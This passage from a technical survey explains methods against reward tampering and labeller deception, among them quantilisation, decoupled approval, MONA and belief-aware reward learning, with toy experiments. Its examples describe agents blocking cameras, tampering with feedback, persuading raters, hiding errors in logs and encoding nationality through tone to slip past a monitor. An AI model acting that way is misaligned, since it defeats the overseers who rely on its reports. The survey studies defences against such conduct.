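For agents that cannot get such reports, the same paper gives another remedy, *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

Suppose there are N states, at most q of them are corrupt, and at least a share 1 − δ of them have observed rewards of δ or more. At least (1 − δ)N states then pass the threshold. Even if all q corrupt states are among them and are worth nothing, the average true reward is at least

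δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)).

With 1,000 states and one corrupt state, the best threshold is about 0.968. At least about 32 states pass it, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and its average true reward is at least 0.94. An agent that always takes the highest observed reward may get no true reward.

Everitt and colleagues tried this on a small grid in which one tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and four good tiles were worth 0.9 each. An ordinary learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. An agent that chose at random among tiles with an observed reward of at least 0.8 had about the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. With only one good tile, its true reward fell to 0.05. The method works only when real successes are much more common than fakes, so it fails if the agent can make a thousand fake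 sandwiches.

### Decoupled approval, line by line

Uesato and colleagues combine approval feedback with decoupling, so the person rates an action other than the one the agent has just taken. The version for *policy gradients*, a common way of training neural networks by trial and error, works as follows.

1. Start with a policy π whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers θ.
2. Observe the current state s.
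3. Draw an action a from the policy and take it. Independently, draw a query k from the same policy.
4. The action a leads to a new state s′. Ask how much the person approves of doing k in state s. The true approval is δ(s, k), but the agent receives a number d that a may have corrupted.
5. Change θ by α × d × ∇log π(k | s), and go back to step 2.

In the last step, α is a small fixed number and ∇log π(k | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes k more likely. A high rating therefore makes the query more likely, and the action the agent took gets no credit. If k always equalled a, this would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

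The person can answer after the agent acts. If the agent tampers with the feedback, the inflated rating goes to whatever action the person was asked to rate, which may well be honest work.

### Why the corruption cancels

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. The agent then receives d = δ(s, k) + c, where c depends on the new state s′, and therefore on the action a, but not on the query k. For example, a button might add a fixed number of points to whatever score the person gives.

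Leaving out α, the expected change in θ is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The final term is a product of two averages because the agent draws a and k independently. The second average is zero. Since ∇log π(k | s) equals ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s), weighting it by the probability π(k | s) and adding up over all queries gives the sum of ∇π(k | s), which is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1. The corruption term therefore disappears, and the expected change is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval. In ordinary training, k and a are the same, so the average cannot be split.

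Suppose the person's true approval is 1 for honest work and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 5 to any feedback. In ordinary training, honest work gets 1 and tampering gets 0 + 5 = 5, so training favours tampering. With decoupled approval and a policy that picks each option half the time, the four combinations of action taken and action judged are equally likely.

| Action taken | Query | Feedback on the query |
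|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Honest work | 1 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 6 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 5 |

Queries about honest work get (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 on average, and queries about tampering get (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The difference is 1, the same as the true difference in approval. If the agent tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 + 5p and 5p, so the difference is still 1.

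The corruption cancels only on average, so it still adds noise. In this example, the agent needs about 100 queries before the difference of 1 is two standard errors above zero. If tampering added 500 points instead of 5, the agent would need about a million queries.

A second version of the method, for *Q-learning*, keeps a running estimate of the approval for each action and needs an extra correction. Suppose the agent tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second. Feedback averages 5.5 for honest work and 4.5 for tampering in the first half, then 1.5 and 0.5 in the second. Honest work scores 1 point higher in both halves. But 90% of the queries about tampering come from the first half, when all feedback was high, and 90% of the queries about honest work come from the second, so the overall averages are 4.1 for tampering and 1.9 for honest work.

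Uesato and colleagues fix this by giving an answer more weight the less likely the agent was to ask for it. The two halves then count equally, and the averages return to 3.5 and 2.5. They tested this on a similar toy problem in which tampering added 10. Over 100 runs, the agent favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% without it, and 0% when the agent received feedback on the action it took.

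### When persuasion raises only its own rating

The proof fails if tampering raises some ratings more than others. Suppose the agent tampers by persuading the rater that persuasion is good. This raises the rating of persuasion from 0 to 5 and leaves honest work at 1. A query about persuasion then gets a 5 if the agent has just used persuasion, which happens with probability p, and a 0 otherwise. The average rating of persuasion is 5p, which is higher than the rating of honest work when p is above 0.2.

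For an agent that starts out using persuasion 10% of the time, the comparison is 0.5 against 1, so training makes persuasion rarer. For one that starts at 30%, it is 1.5 against 1, so training makes persuasion more common, which widens the difference further. Decoupling still improves on ordinary training, which would favour persuasion from any starting point. But the threshold, 20% here, falls as persuasion adds more points, and would be 1% if it added 100. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that a weaker guarantee holds when actions that mislead the labeller are rare enough, but they have not proved one.

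The calculation also assumes that the rater recovers after each step. If the rater stays persuaded, they will answer every later query about persuasion with a 5, even if the agent rarely uses it. An agent that tries persuasion once in a hundred steps on average has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 steps without trying it.

Chatbots are an even harder case. The rater has to read an answer to rate it, so a misleading answer can mislead the rater even when it is used only as the query. Sampling a separate answer to show the user does not prevent this. Myopia does not help much either, because training on single answers is already myopic.

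### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D environment for studying tampering. The agent controls a figure that collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the figure stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The environment stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

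The approval came from a neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards, and it did not penalise tampering.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
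| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to short-sighted training on approval. These agents went after the apples but tampered with any block they came across on the way. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, it lowered the rate to that of the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The figures average only two training runs per method, but tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between runs for every method except ordinary reinforcement learning.

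In a second task, the approving network had learned to disapprove of tampering. Ordinary training led to tampering in 68% of episodes, while all the approval methods led to it in only 1% to 3%, with or without decoupling. Decoupling may therefore matter mainly when the rater does not recognise tampering and the agent comes across chances to tamper during its work.

The method can help even when the assumption behind the proof doesn't hold, as in the apple tasks. In 1,000 random toy worlds where the assumption did hold, decoupled approval came within 20% of the approver's own return every time, while approval of the action taken did so in 35% of them. No people gave ratings in any of these experiments, so the results don't show whether people can give accurate enough approval.

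### Short-sighted training for language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies short-sighted training to language models without decoupling the query from the action. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want, and no single step would have been enough. For example, an agent might block the camera on Monday to get better ratings later in the week.

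In the first MONA experiment, a model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program to solve it. Another model rated the tests for correctness, and the program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. In ordinary training, the program's reward also reinforced the tests, so the model learned to write correct but trivial ones that were easy to pass, such as tests that all expect the same output. MONA used the same ratings but did not use the program's reward to train the model's test writing. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate high-quality tests.

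In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely penalised this. Under MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

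In both experiments, MONA prevented a trick that the rater had not detected, as expected under the second view. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asks Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, why the short-sighted model did not write trivial tests anyway, since those are also correct. Lindner replies that the rating model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

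The answer matters because MONA removes the reward for preparing a trick but does not penalise the preparation. If raters scored trivial and thorough tests equally, the result would depend on which kind the model was already inclined to write. Lindner expects that preparing a trick will usually look at least slightly odd to a person, who will then rate it lower than normal work.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. For instance, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected output for each test, so the experimenters penalized long programs. Lindner argues that this limit is acceptable because an agent has fewer ways to fool a rater in one step than in ten.

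### Approval that depends on outcomes

The protection can disappear if raters base their approval on an action's outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision after each rewrite, and the reward for that decision served as approval of the rewrite. The fixed copy responded to tone, so the model in training learned to hint at nationality again. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the rater, not on its real consequences.

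Foresight ratings conflict with the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues recommend for shopping assistants. Waiting for the outcome exposes a false claim about a television, but it also lets an agent earn approval for outcomes it has rigged. Hindsight seems better for an assistant that can influence only one conversation, and foresight for an agent that can interfere with its own sensors over many steps.

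There are many options between the two. In the safest one Farquhar and colleagues describe, raters approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option, which they expect to be right in many cases, is for raters to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Raters could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the raters would then unknowingly approve the trick. At the other extreme, raters wait to see the whole outcome, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

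### What raters have to foresee

All of these methods need raters who can judge where an action will lead. The proofs for decoupled approval assume that taking the most approved action at each step also gives the best result in the long run. Decoupling makes the rater's job harder, because raters often judge an action that the agent does not take, so they never see its result.

The size of an action matters too. People can judge "fetch a plate" more easily than a small movement of a robot's elbow, but an agent can carry out a whole trick within one large action. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that raters can evaluate accurately. They add that the steps may have to be very short for an agent far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short.

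Ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 99% chance that a bridge will hold, and believes the rater knows whether it will. If the rater gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the robot crosses. If the rater instead gives −1,000 to crossing a bridge that collapses, the expected rating for crossing falls to about −9, and the robot takes the detour.

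Richard Ngo argued in 2020, in an objection that Filan puts to Lindner, that an agent can exploit a rater's mistakes about what will follow from an action. Suppose an agent is writing a book and a person rates each paragraph. The person imagines the book that would follow from the first paragraph and approves because it would sell well, without realising that it would be pro-AI propaganda. The agent can then carry out a long plan that nobody wanted, even though it optimises only one rating at a time.

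Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their causal model of MONA, an agent still has an incentive to make the rater expect good consequences from its current action, though it has none to control later states or rewards. They recommend combining MONA with methods that help the rater judge single actions, so in practice the second view depends on the first.

But the raters' foresight does not have to be perfect. In a grid world called Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this. The agent can block the camera, push in two boxes and score twice. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Even when the errors were large, there was some planning horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. Planning further ahead made up for the errors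 in the approval, but when the agent planned too far ahead, it blocked the camera again.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval in this grid world with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance of the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance of camera-blocking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. In the original MONA data, the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time with exact approval, while under ordinary training it blocked the camera 91.5% of the time.

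The absence of camera-blocking is weak evidence of safety. Training lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with around a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. As Heath notes, an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat. With longer training, the agent might become capable and honest, or it might start blocking the camera again.

### The cost of short-sighted training

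Short-sighted training gives up good plans that raters do not understand. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. A program that depended on their approval would have had no reason to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that, almost by definition, MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning.

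An agent trained this way can still outperform its raters. Suppose raters score each action by the return an expert would get by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which picks the highest-scoring action at every step does at least as well as the expert. For example, the expert might usually take a route worth 6, but recognise a route worth 8 when someone suggests it. The agent can suggest that route and make similar improvements at every later step. If raters instead score each action by the return from the best possible play afterwards, the agent plays optimally. However, raters who could score Go moves this way would already have understood move 37.

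Giving up measured reward matters more when engineers can trust that reward. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so an agent that earns less reward loses more games. In the programming experiment, the measured reward was faulty, and the model that earned less of it wrote better programs. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring, except where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

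The safety gained in return is only partial. A short-sighted agent has no incentive to prepare a trick, but it may do so by accident if the first steps happen to look good. Once only one step remains, taking it can earn a high rating immediately. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such tricks, because they expect long tricks to be hard to find by accident.

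## Third view: model the labeller's errors

On the third view, misleading the labeller does harm because the learner misinterprets the label. If a person praises a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand is only between the ball and the camera, the praise is still good evidence that the person wants the ball grasped. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this example to argue that a learner should assign feedback to the behaviour the person believed they saw. A learner with an accurate model of the person's beliefs could reward grasping, and blocking the camera would not increase the hand's reward.

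Modelling the labeller's errors would let engineers learn from labellers who are fooled, as long as the engineers know how the labellers are fooled. It also wouldn't require the agent to be short-sighted, so the agent could still carry out good plans that its labellers do not understand.

### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) starts with a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A sufficiently capable program could get more reward by making its sensors always report 1, a form of tampering called *wireheading*. A program that maximised a *utility function*, a score for each state of the world, would have no reason to tamper with its sensors, but somebody would have to write that function by hand.

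Everitt and Hutter's agent instead treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. It starts with a probability for each candidate function. If it receives reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate that gives s a value other than r, then calculates expected utility from the remaining candidates.

By itself, this change leaves the agent with the same incentive to tamper as before, because all the remaining candidates give the state a score of r, so the expected utility always equals the reward. Suppose the agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and makes the sensor report 1, it will rule out the first possibility. It values this plan at 1 because it expects to end up certain that losing is good.

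Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look is cheating. Their agent may therefore take an action only if the rewards it predicts match the rewards its beliefs about utility imply. For a lost game, those beliefs imply a two-thirds chance of a reward of −1 and a one-third chance of a reward of 1. With the altered sensor, the agent predicts a reward of 1 for certain, so the rule forbids the plan.

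Among the permitted actions, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of an action a is

V(a) = the sum over s and u of B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

where B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and C(u) is the agent's current probability for utility function u. Reward no longer appears in the formula. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

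In a toy test with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, an ordinary agent always chose a state in which the sensor falsely showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states in which the sensor was accurate.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, which is a bigger problem for human labels. If a person mistakes a wax pear for food and presses the button, the reward is wrong without any tampering, and the agent would conclude that wax pears are valuable. To avoid that conclusion, it needs a model of what the person saw and believed.

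### What the labels determine

Lang and colleagues arrange the labeller's beliefs B(s | o) in a matrix **B**, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible course of events. If G lists the true returns, **B**·G lists the returns the labeller expects after each observation. Standard RLHF treats these expectations as the true returns, and so trains the policy to maximise J_obs. A corrected learner instead looks for a G for which **B**·G reproduces the labeller's choices.

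The correction works well for random errors in what the labeller sees. Suppose two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the labeller sees the true outcome two-thirds of the time. A labeller who knows this expects a return of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0 after seeing the first outcome and 1 after seeing the second. The labels therefore differ by 1, but a learner that knows **B** can recover the true difference of 3.

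It fails if two outcomes always look the same. Suppose a real sandwich is worth 10 and a perfect fake is worth 0, and a labeller who sees either one thinks there is a 60% chance that it is real. They expect a return of 6. Comparisons with an empty room, worth 0, tell the learner only that

0.6 × (value of a real sandwich) + 0.4 × (value of a fake) = 6.

Values of 10 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 6 and 6, and 0 and 15. A learner that settles on the last pair will make fakes, even though its model of the labeller's beliefs is exactly right.

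Theorem 5.2 gives the general rule. With unlimited comparisons and a known **B**, another return function G̃ predicts the same choices as the true one, G, exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c.

Here c is a constant that does not affect the choice of policy. G′ is a change to the returns that averages to zero under the labeller's beliefs after every observation. G′ must also result from changing the rewards of individual states, since a return is a sum of such rewards. The set of all such G′ is the *ambiguity*. In the sandwich example, it includes adding 2 to the value of a real sandwich and subtracting 3 from the value of a fake, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

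Lang and colleagues call every G̃ of this form *feedback-compatible*. A learner that corrects for the labeller's errors can infer any of these functions, and some lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF. For example, suppose ham and cheese sandwiches are worth 1 each and look the same in their wrappers, while soup is worth 2. Standard RLHF chooses the soup. If the labeller thinks both fillings are equally likely, the corrected learner can just as well infer that ham is worth 5 and cheese −3, and bring ham.

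### The corrected learner in four cases

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on the software assistant, with a simulated labeller whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. They fitted reward models to the labeller's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of event sequences, then computed the best policy for each model. In each case, all ten training runs gave the same policy.

| Task and chance of success | Labeller's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | Corrected learner |
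|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs CUDA, logs errors | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% chance of a quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs NumPy quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% chance of a quiet success | Installs NumPy with verbose logging | Installs NumPy quietly (best) |

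Standard RLHF never finds the best policy, and the corrected learner finds it in three of the four cases.

The correction fails in the first case because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log with or without the suffix that hides errors. Both kinds of success are worth 11, but the labels determine only their average. If the labeller thinks both kinds are equally likely, the learner can add x to the value of a success with the suffix, subtract x from the value of a success without it, and still fit the labels. Hiding errors then seems worth 3 + x/2 and logging them 3.5 − x/2, so hiding them seems better whenever x is above 0.5.

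The second case also contains ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. The theory therefore explains only two of the successes, both in the NumPy example.

The correction changes what the agent learns but not what the labeller believes. In the second case, the assistant rightly stops after the drivers, but the suspicious labeller still values its silent log at −4.4 instead of 1. Anyone who judges the finished assistant from its logs will therefore think it has done badly. Such conflicts can arise even when the agent has the right goals. Garber, Subramani and colleagues prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an assistant that shares a rational person's goals sometimes does best by not deferring to them, if each has information the other lacks. If the model of the labeller's beliefs is wrong, the correction can also lead the agent to ignore justified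 complaints.

### Where the ambiguity disappears

The NumPy example also has two sequences of events that look the same, because the log is silent whether the assistant installs NumPy quietly or stops after Python. The learner can still work out each sequence's return, because the rewards that add up to it also appear in other sequences whose logs are unambiguous.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, trying to install NumPy without Python and failing is worth −1, and installing Python and then failing to install NumPy is worth 0. Each of these produces a log that the labeller reads correctly. The difference between the two failures shows that installing Python is worth 1, so installing Python and then stopping must also be worth 1. If the labeller thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a quiet success and values it at 1.5, then

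0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (value of a quiet success) = 1.5,

which makes a quiet success worth 6. The learner now has the true value of every sequence and can choose the quiet installation.

Timing can resolve an ambiguity in a similar way. Lang and colleagues construct a case with two hidden states that look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time. A short delay might therefore suggest an 80:20 mixture of the two states and a long one a 50:50 mixture, so the labels would give two equations for the two unknown values. This method doesn't work for the two kinds of CUDA success, because the labeller always sees them as the same mixture.

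### Small errors in the assumed beliefs

Engineers will never know a labeller's beliefs exactly, so it matters how much a small mistake costs. Theorem 5.4 answers this for cases without ambiguity. Let ρ be a limit on the error in the assumed belief matrix, and let G̃ be the return function that best fits the labels under that matrix. If ρ is small enough, then

size of (G̃ − G) ≤ ρ × (size of G) × K.

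The number K depends on the true belief matrix and on which return functions are possible in the task, but not on ρ. Halving the error in the assumed beliefs therefore halves the bound. The error in any policy's average return has the same bound, so the policy that looks best under G̃ falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound.

However, K can be very large if the labeller's beliefs barely distinguish between two possible return functions. In the NumPy example, suppose the labeller gives quiet success a 10% chance and the engineers assume 5%. They will calculate that a quiet success is worth 11 instead of 6. If the labeller gives it a 90% chance and they assume 85%, they will get about 6.3. The same five-point mistake causes a much larger error when the labeller thinks a quiet success is unlikely, because the learner then has to infer its value from a small effect on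 the label.

The theorem's guarantee does not hold if there is ambiguity. In the first CUDA case, the learner modelled the labeller's beliefs exactly and still chose the wrong policy.

### Learning beliefs from the same labels

This approach requires an estimate of the labeller's beliefs, which may differ from one labeller to the next. One idea is to infer both the beliefs and the labeller's values from the labels.

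The CUDA example shows why this is difficult. One labeller thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. They value a run with no failure at 1 and, because they dislike concealment, a hidden failure at −5, so they value the silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A second labeller is certain that the log hides a failure, but finds error messages annoying and values a hidden failure at −2, so they also value the silent log at −2. If both value a visible failure at −4, they will make the same choices, even though the first wants the assistant to log its errors and the second wants it to hide them.

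This is a case of the general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which any reward function can explain any behaviour and preferring simpler explanations does not identify the right one. The problem remains even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever policy the learner follows, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret, as in Everitt and colleagues' theorem on corrupted rewards.

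If people always chose rationally, a learner could resolve much of the uncertainty about their goals by watching them in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may not work for people who make mistakes, because new mistakes can explain their behaviour in each new environment.

The result does not rule out learning about errors whose form is known in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. When collecting labels, engineers could ask people what they think happened as well as how good it was. The answers would give separate evidence about people's beliefs, but only if people describe those beliefs accurately. That assumption seems reasonable for a question like "Did the installation fail?" and less so for vague suspicions.

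### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A labeller's choice can also depend on what they expect the agent to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A labeller who thinks the car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road. If the trained car then drives worse than the labeller expected, it may go over the edge.

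One model of preferences assumes that the labeller judges each action as if the agent will afterwards follow an imagined policy, π_belief. Common models instead assume that the labeller adds up the rewards in a clip of the agent's behaviour, or expects the agent to act optimally afterwards.

Dandekar and colleagues tested this by priming human participants to change their beliefs about the agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. People with the same goals can therefore label the same behaviour differently. Dandekar and colleagues define a labeller's beliefs as ideal when they lead to choices that let training produce the best policy possible from the available comparisons. In separate simulations, the agent usually performed best when the labeller's beliefs were closest to this ideal, and it was often a mistake for the labeller to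 assume that the agent was perfect.

They also bound the cost of a mistaken belief in a simplified setting, where labellers compare single steps without random error and training follows every preference. Suppose the labeller's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ. The trained policy then loses at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the *discount factor*, the weight on reward one step later relative to reward now. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can cost up to 10.

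The study supports the claim that models of labellers need to include beliefs, but it makes the task harder. The matrix **B** represents what the labeller thinks has happened, and π_belief represents what they expect to happen next. Since simple priming can change preferences, engineers might be able to brief labellers accurately instead of guessing what they believe. But an agent's own behaviour might also change what labellers expect of it, and the theorems about **B** assume that the way labellers form beliefs stays fixed.

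### Features instead of whole histories

People do not assign a probability to every possible course of events. Even a short log is compatible with a huge number of them, and nobody could write out the matrix **B** for a real task. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this, and in later work Lang and Forré replace probabilities over histories with beliefs about *features*, such as "the hand grasped the ball".

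In this model, the return of a course of events is a weighted sum of the features it contains, where each weight is how much the person values that feature. The labeller uses the same weights but applies them to the features they believe are present. Suppose a fake sandwich scores 10 on a clean table and 7 on a dirty one. If the learner knows that the labeller believed there was food in both scenes and saw the dirt in the second, it can infer that food is worth 10 and dirt −3. The scene with the clean table contains neither food nor dirt, so its true return is 0.

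This resolves the earlier ambiguity between real and fake sandwiches, even though every label in the example comes from a fooled labeller. The earlier model gave each kind of sandwich its own unknown value, whereas this one assigns the unknown value to food and describes both kinds of sandwich by how much food they contain.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the labels leave no ambiguity about the return function. A sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible course of events equal a weighted sum of the feature combinations that various observations lead the labeller to believe in. The labeller can meet this condition even if they are wrong about every scene. But if they never suspect poison in anything they see, we cannot learn from their labels how bad they think poison is.

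The model of the labeller can use different features from the labeller's own. Lang and Forré say that a model *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the true one allows. They prove that a model can replace the true one if it covers it and is also complete. One way to obtain coverage is to find features that translate into the labeller's features by a linear formula that also fits the labeller's beliefs. A richer set of features makes coverage easier but completeness harder, because the learner has to work out more unknown values from the same labels.

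Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data. They are hopeful because researchers have found linear maps from the internal states of language models to features that people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and the work is theoretical and does not test the idea on real labellers.

This approach also requires knowing which features are really present. In the sandwich example, this meant knowing both that there was no food and that the labeller believed there was some. A foundation model may represent both facts, but engineers would still have to find the feature that tracks food and distinguish it from one that tracks what people think is food.

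## Fourth view: define the goal over a model of the world

Extra sensors, decoupled ratings and models of the labeller's errors all aim to make labels reflect the world more accurately. On the fourth view, none of them is enough while the agent's goal is a function of labels or sensor readings, because some state of the world will produce the right readings without the outcome the engineers want. The system should instead learn a model of the world, and engineers should define the agent's goal in terms of that model.

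The best argument for this view is that an agent has to know how a trick works to carry it out, so its model of the world already contains the information needed to reject the trick. An agent that plans to put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera can predict what the camera will show only because its model includes the photograph. That knowledge helps the agent cheat if its goal is the camera image, but if the goal is food in the modelled room, the plan gets a low score because the model shows a photograph there and no food. This holds even if no engineer has ever thought of photographs.

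Improvements in the agent's model then help the engineers, because an agent that pursues food gets better at telling food from fakes. If it pursued sensor readings instead, it would find more ways to fake them. Taylor and colleagues consider this approach more scalable than building sensors that are harder to deceive. They suggest that all reward hacking can be seen as a failure to specify suitable goals about the environment.

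The hard part is specifying such a goal. Taylor and colleagues cite frameworks by Dewey and Hibbard in which engineers supply a way to represent states of the world, a starting probability for each possible utility function, and a rule connecting utilities to what the agent observes. Everitt and Hutter's agent, which treats reward as evidence about utility, provides such a rule in some cases. Engineers must still supply the other two, and a goal about food is useless unless they can identify food in the agent's representation of the world.

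### Distance from a real sandwich

Taylor and colleagues propose a way to specify food as a goal without first finding what represents it in the model. Suppose the system has learned a model in which each state of the world, S, is a very long list of numbers. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the engineers record the state the system infers as the goal state, G. The system's task is to bring about states similar to G.

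Comparing the full lists would not work well, because most of the numbers describe things like the lighting or the person's clothes. The engineers therefore need a function φ that compresses each state into a short list. The utility of a state is then

U(S) = −(distance between φ(S) and φ(G)).

This approach depends heavily on the choice of φ. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing it so that a simple function of φ(S) predicts what the system would observe after S, for anything it might do next. In an invented example, φ could record the expected results of three actions, with a 1 for a result consistent with a sandwich and a 0 for one that isn't.

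| State | Leave the camera alone | Move the camera | Cut the object open | Distance from G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sandwich | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph in front of the lens, rock on the scale | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 1.4 |
| Simulated world fed to the sensors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The real sandwich and the photograph produce the same observations now, but moving the camera would reveal the edge of the paper. A φ that predicts future observations therefore has to distinguish them, and the real sandwich gets the higher utility. The agent doesn't have to move the camera, since its model already predicts what the camera would show if it did.

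### When nothing later exposes the fake

In the table's last state, the system has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a virtual world it built, which Ring and Orseau call a *delusion box*. Whatever the system does next, the box produces the observations a real sandwich would have produced. Nothing makes a φ chosen only for prediction separate this state from the one with a real sandwich, so the empty room gets full utility.

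Taylor and colleagues don't see why a system would go to this trouble for a sandwich, since making one is probably easier than programming a virtual world. They think a system is more likely to do this when the real task is very difficult.

People might try to expose such a simulation by asking for an experiment. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) gives two reasons why this can fail. The sensors that record the result may be beyond repair, or the agent may have tampered with the equipment that carries out the experiment, so people see something quite different from what they asked for. Running experiments through the sensors and motors that the agent itself relies on might help, because sabotaging those would also limit what the agent can do.

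Taylor and colleagues suggest a different repair, which takes account of how the system reached a state. They would restrict φ to *slow features*, which cannot change much from one moment to the next. Just before entering the simulation, the system can still back out and observe that there is no sandwich. That state therefore predicts different observations from a real sandwich, and φ places the two far apart. If the two are 10 units apart and φ can move by at most 1 unit per step, the simulated world must still be at least 9 units from the real sandwich just after the switch.

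This guarantee weakens with time. The minimum distance is 8 after two steps in the simulation and zero after ten. Since the simulated sandwich predicts the same observations as a real one, choosing φ for prediction favours letting the distance shrink. The restriction also doesn't stop the agent from bringing a real sandwich, starting the simulation, and then letting someone take the sandwich away. That would be a poor plan for serving one lunch, but an agent whose goal was to keep a room stocked for a year might choose it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the repair is worth exploring but still needs to be stated formally and tested.

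### Yudkowsky's toy problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Taylor's co-authors, describes a toy problem on Arbital that puts the difficulty in terms of a few variables. At each moment:

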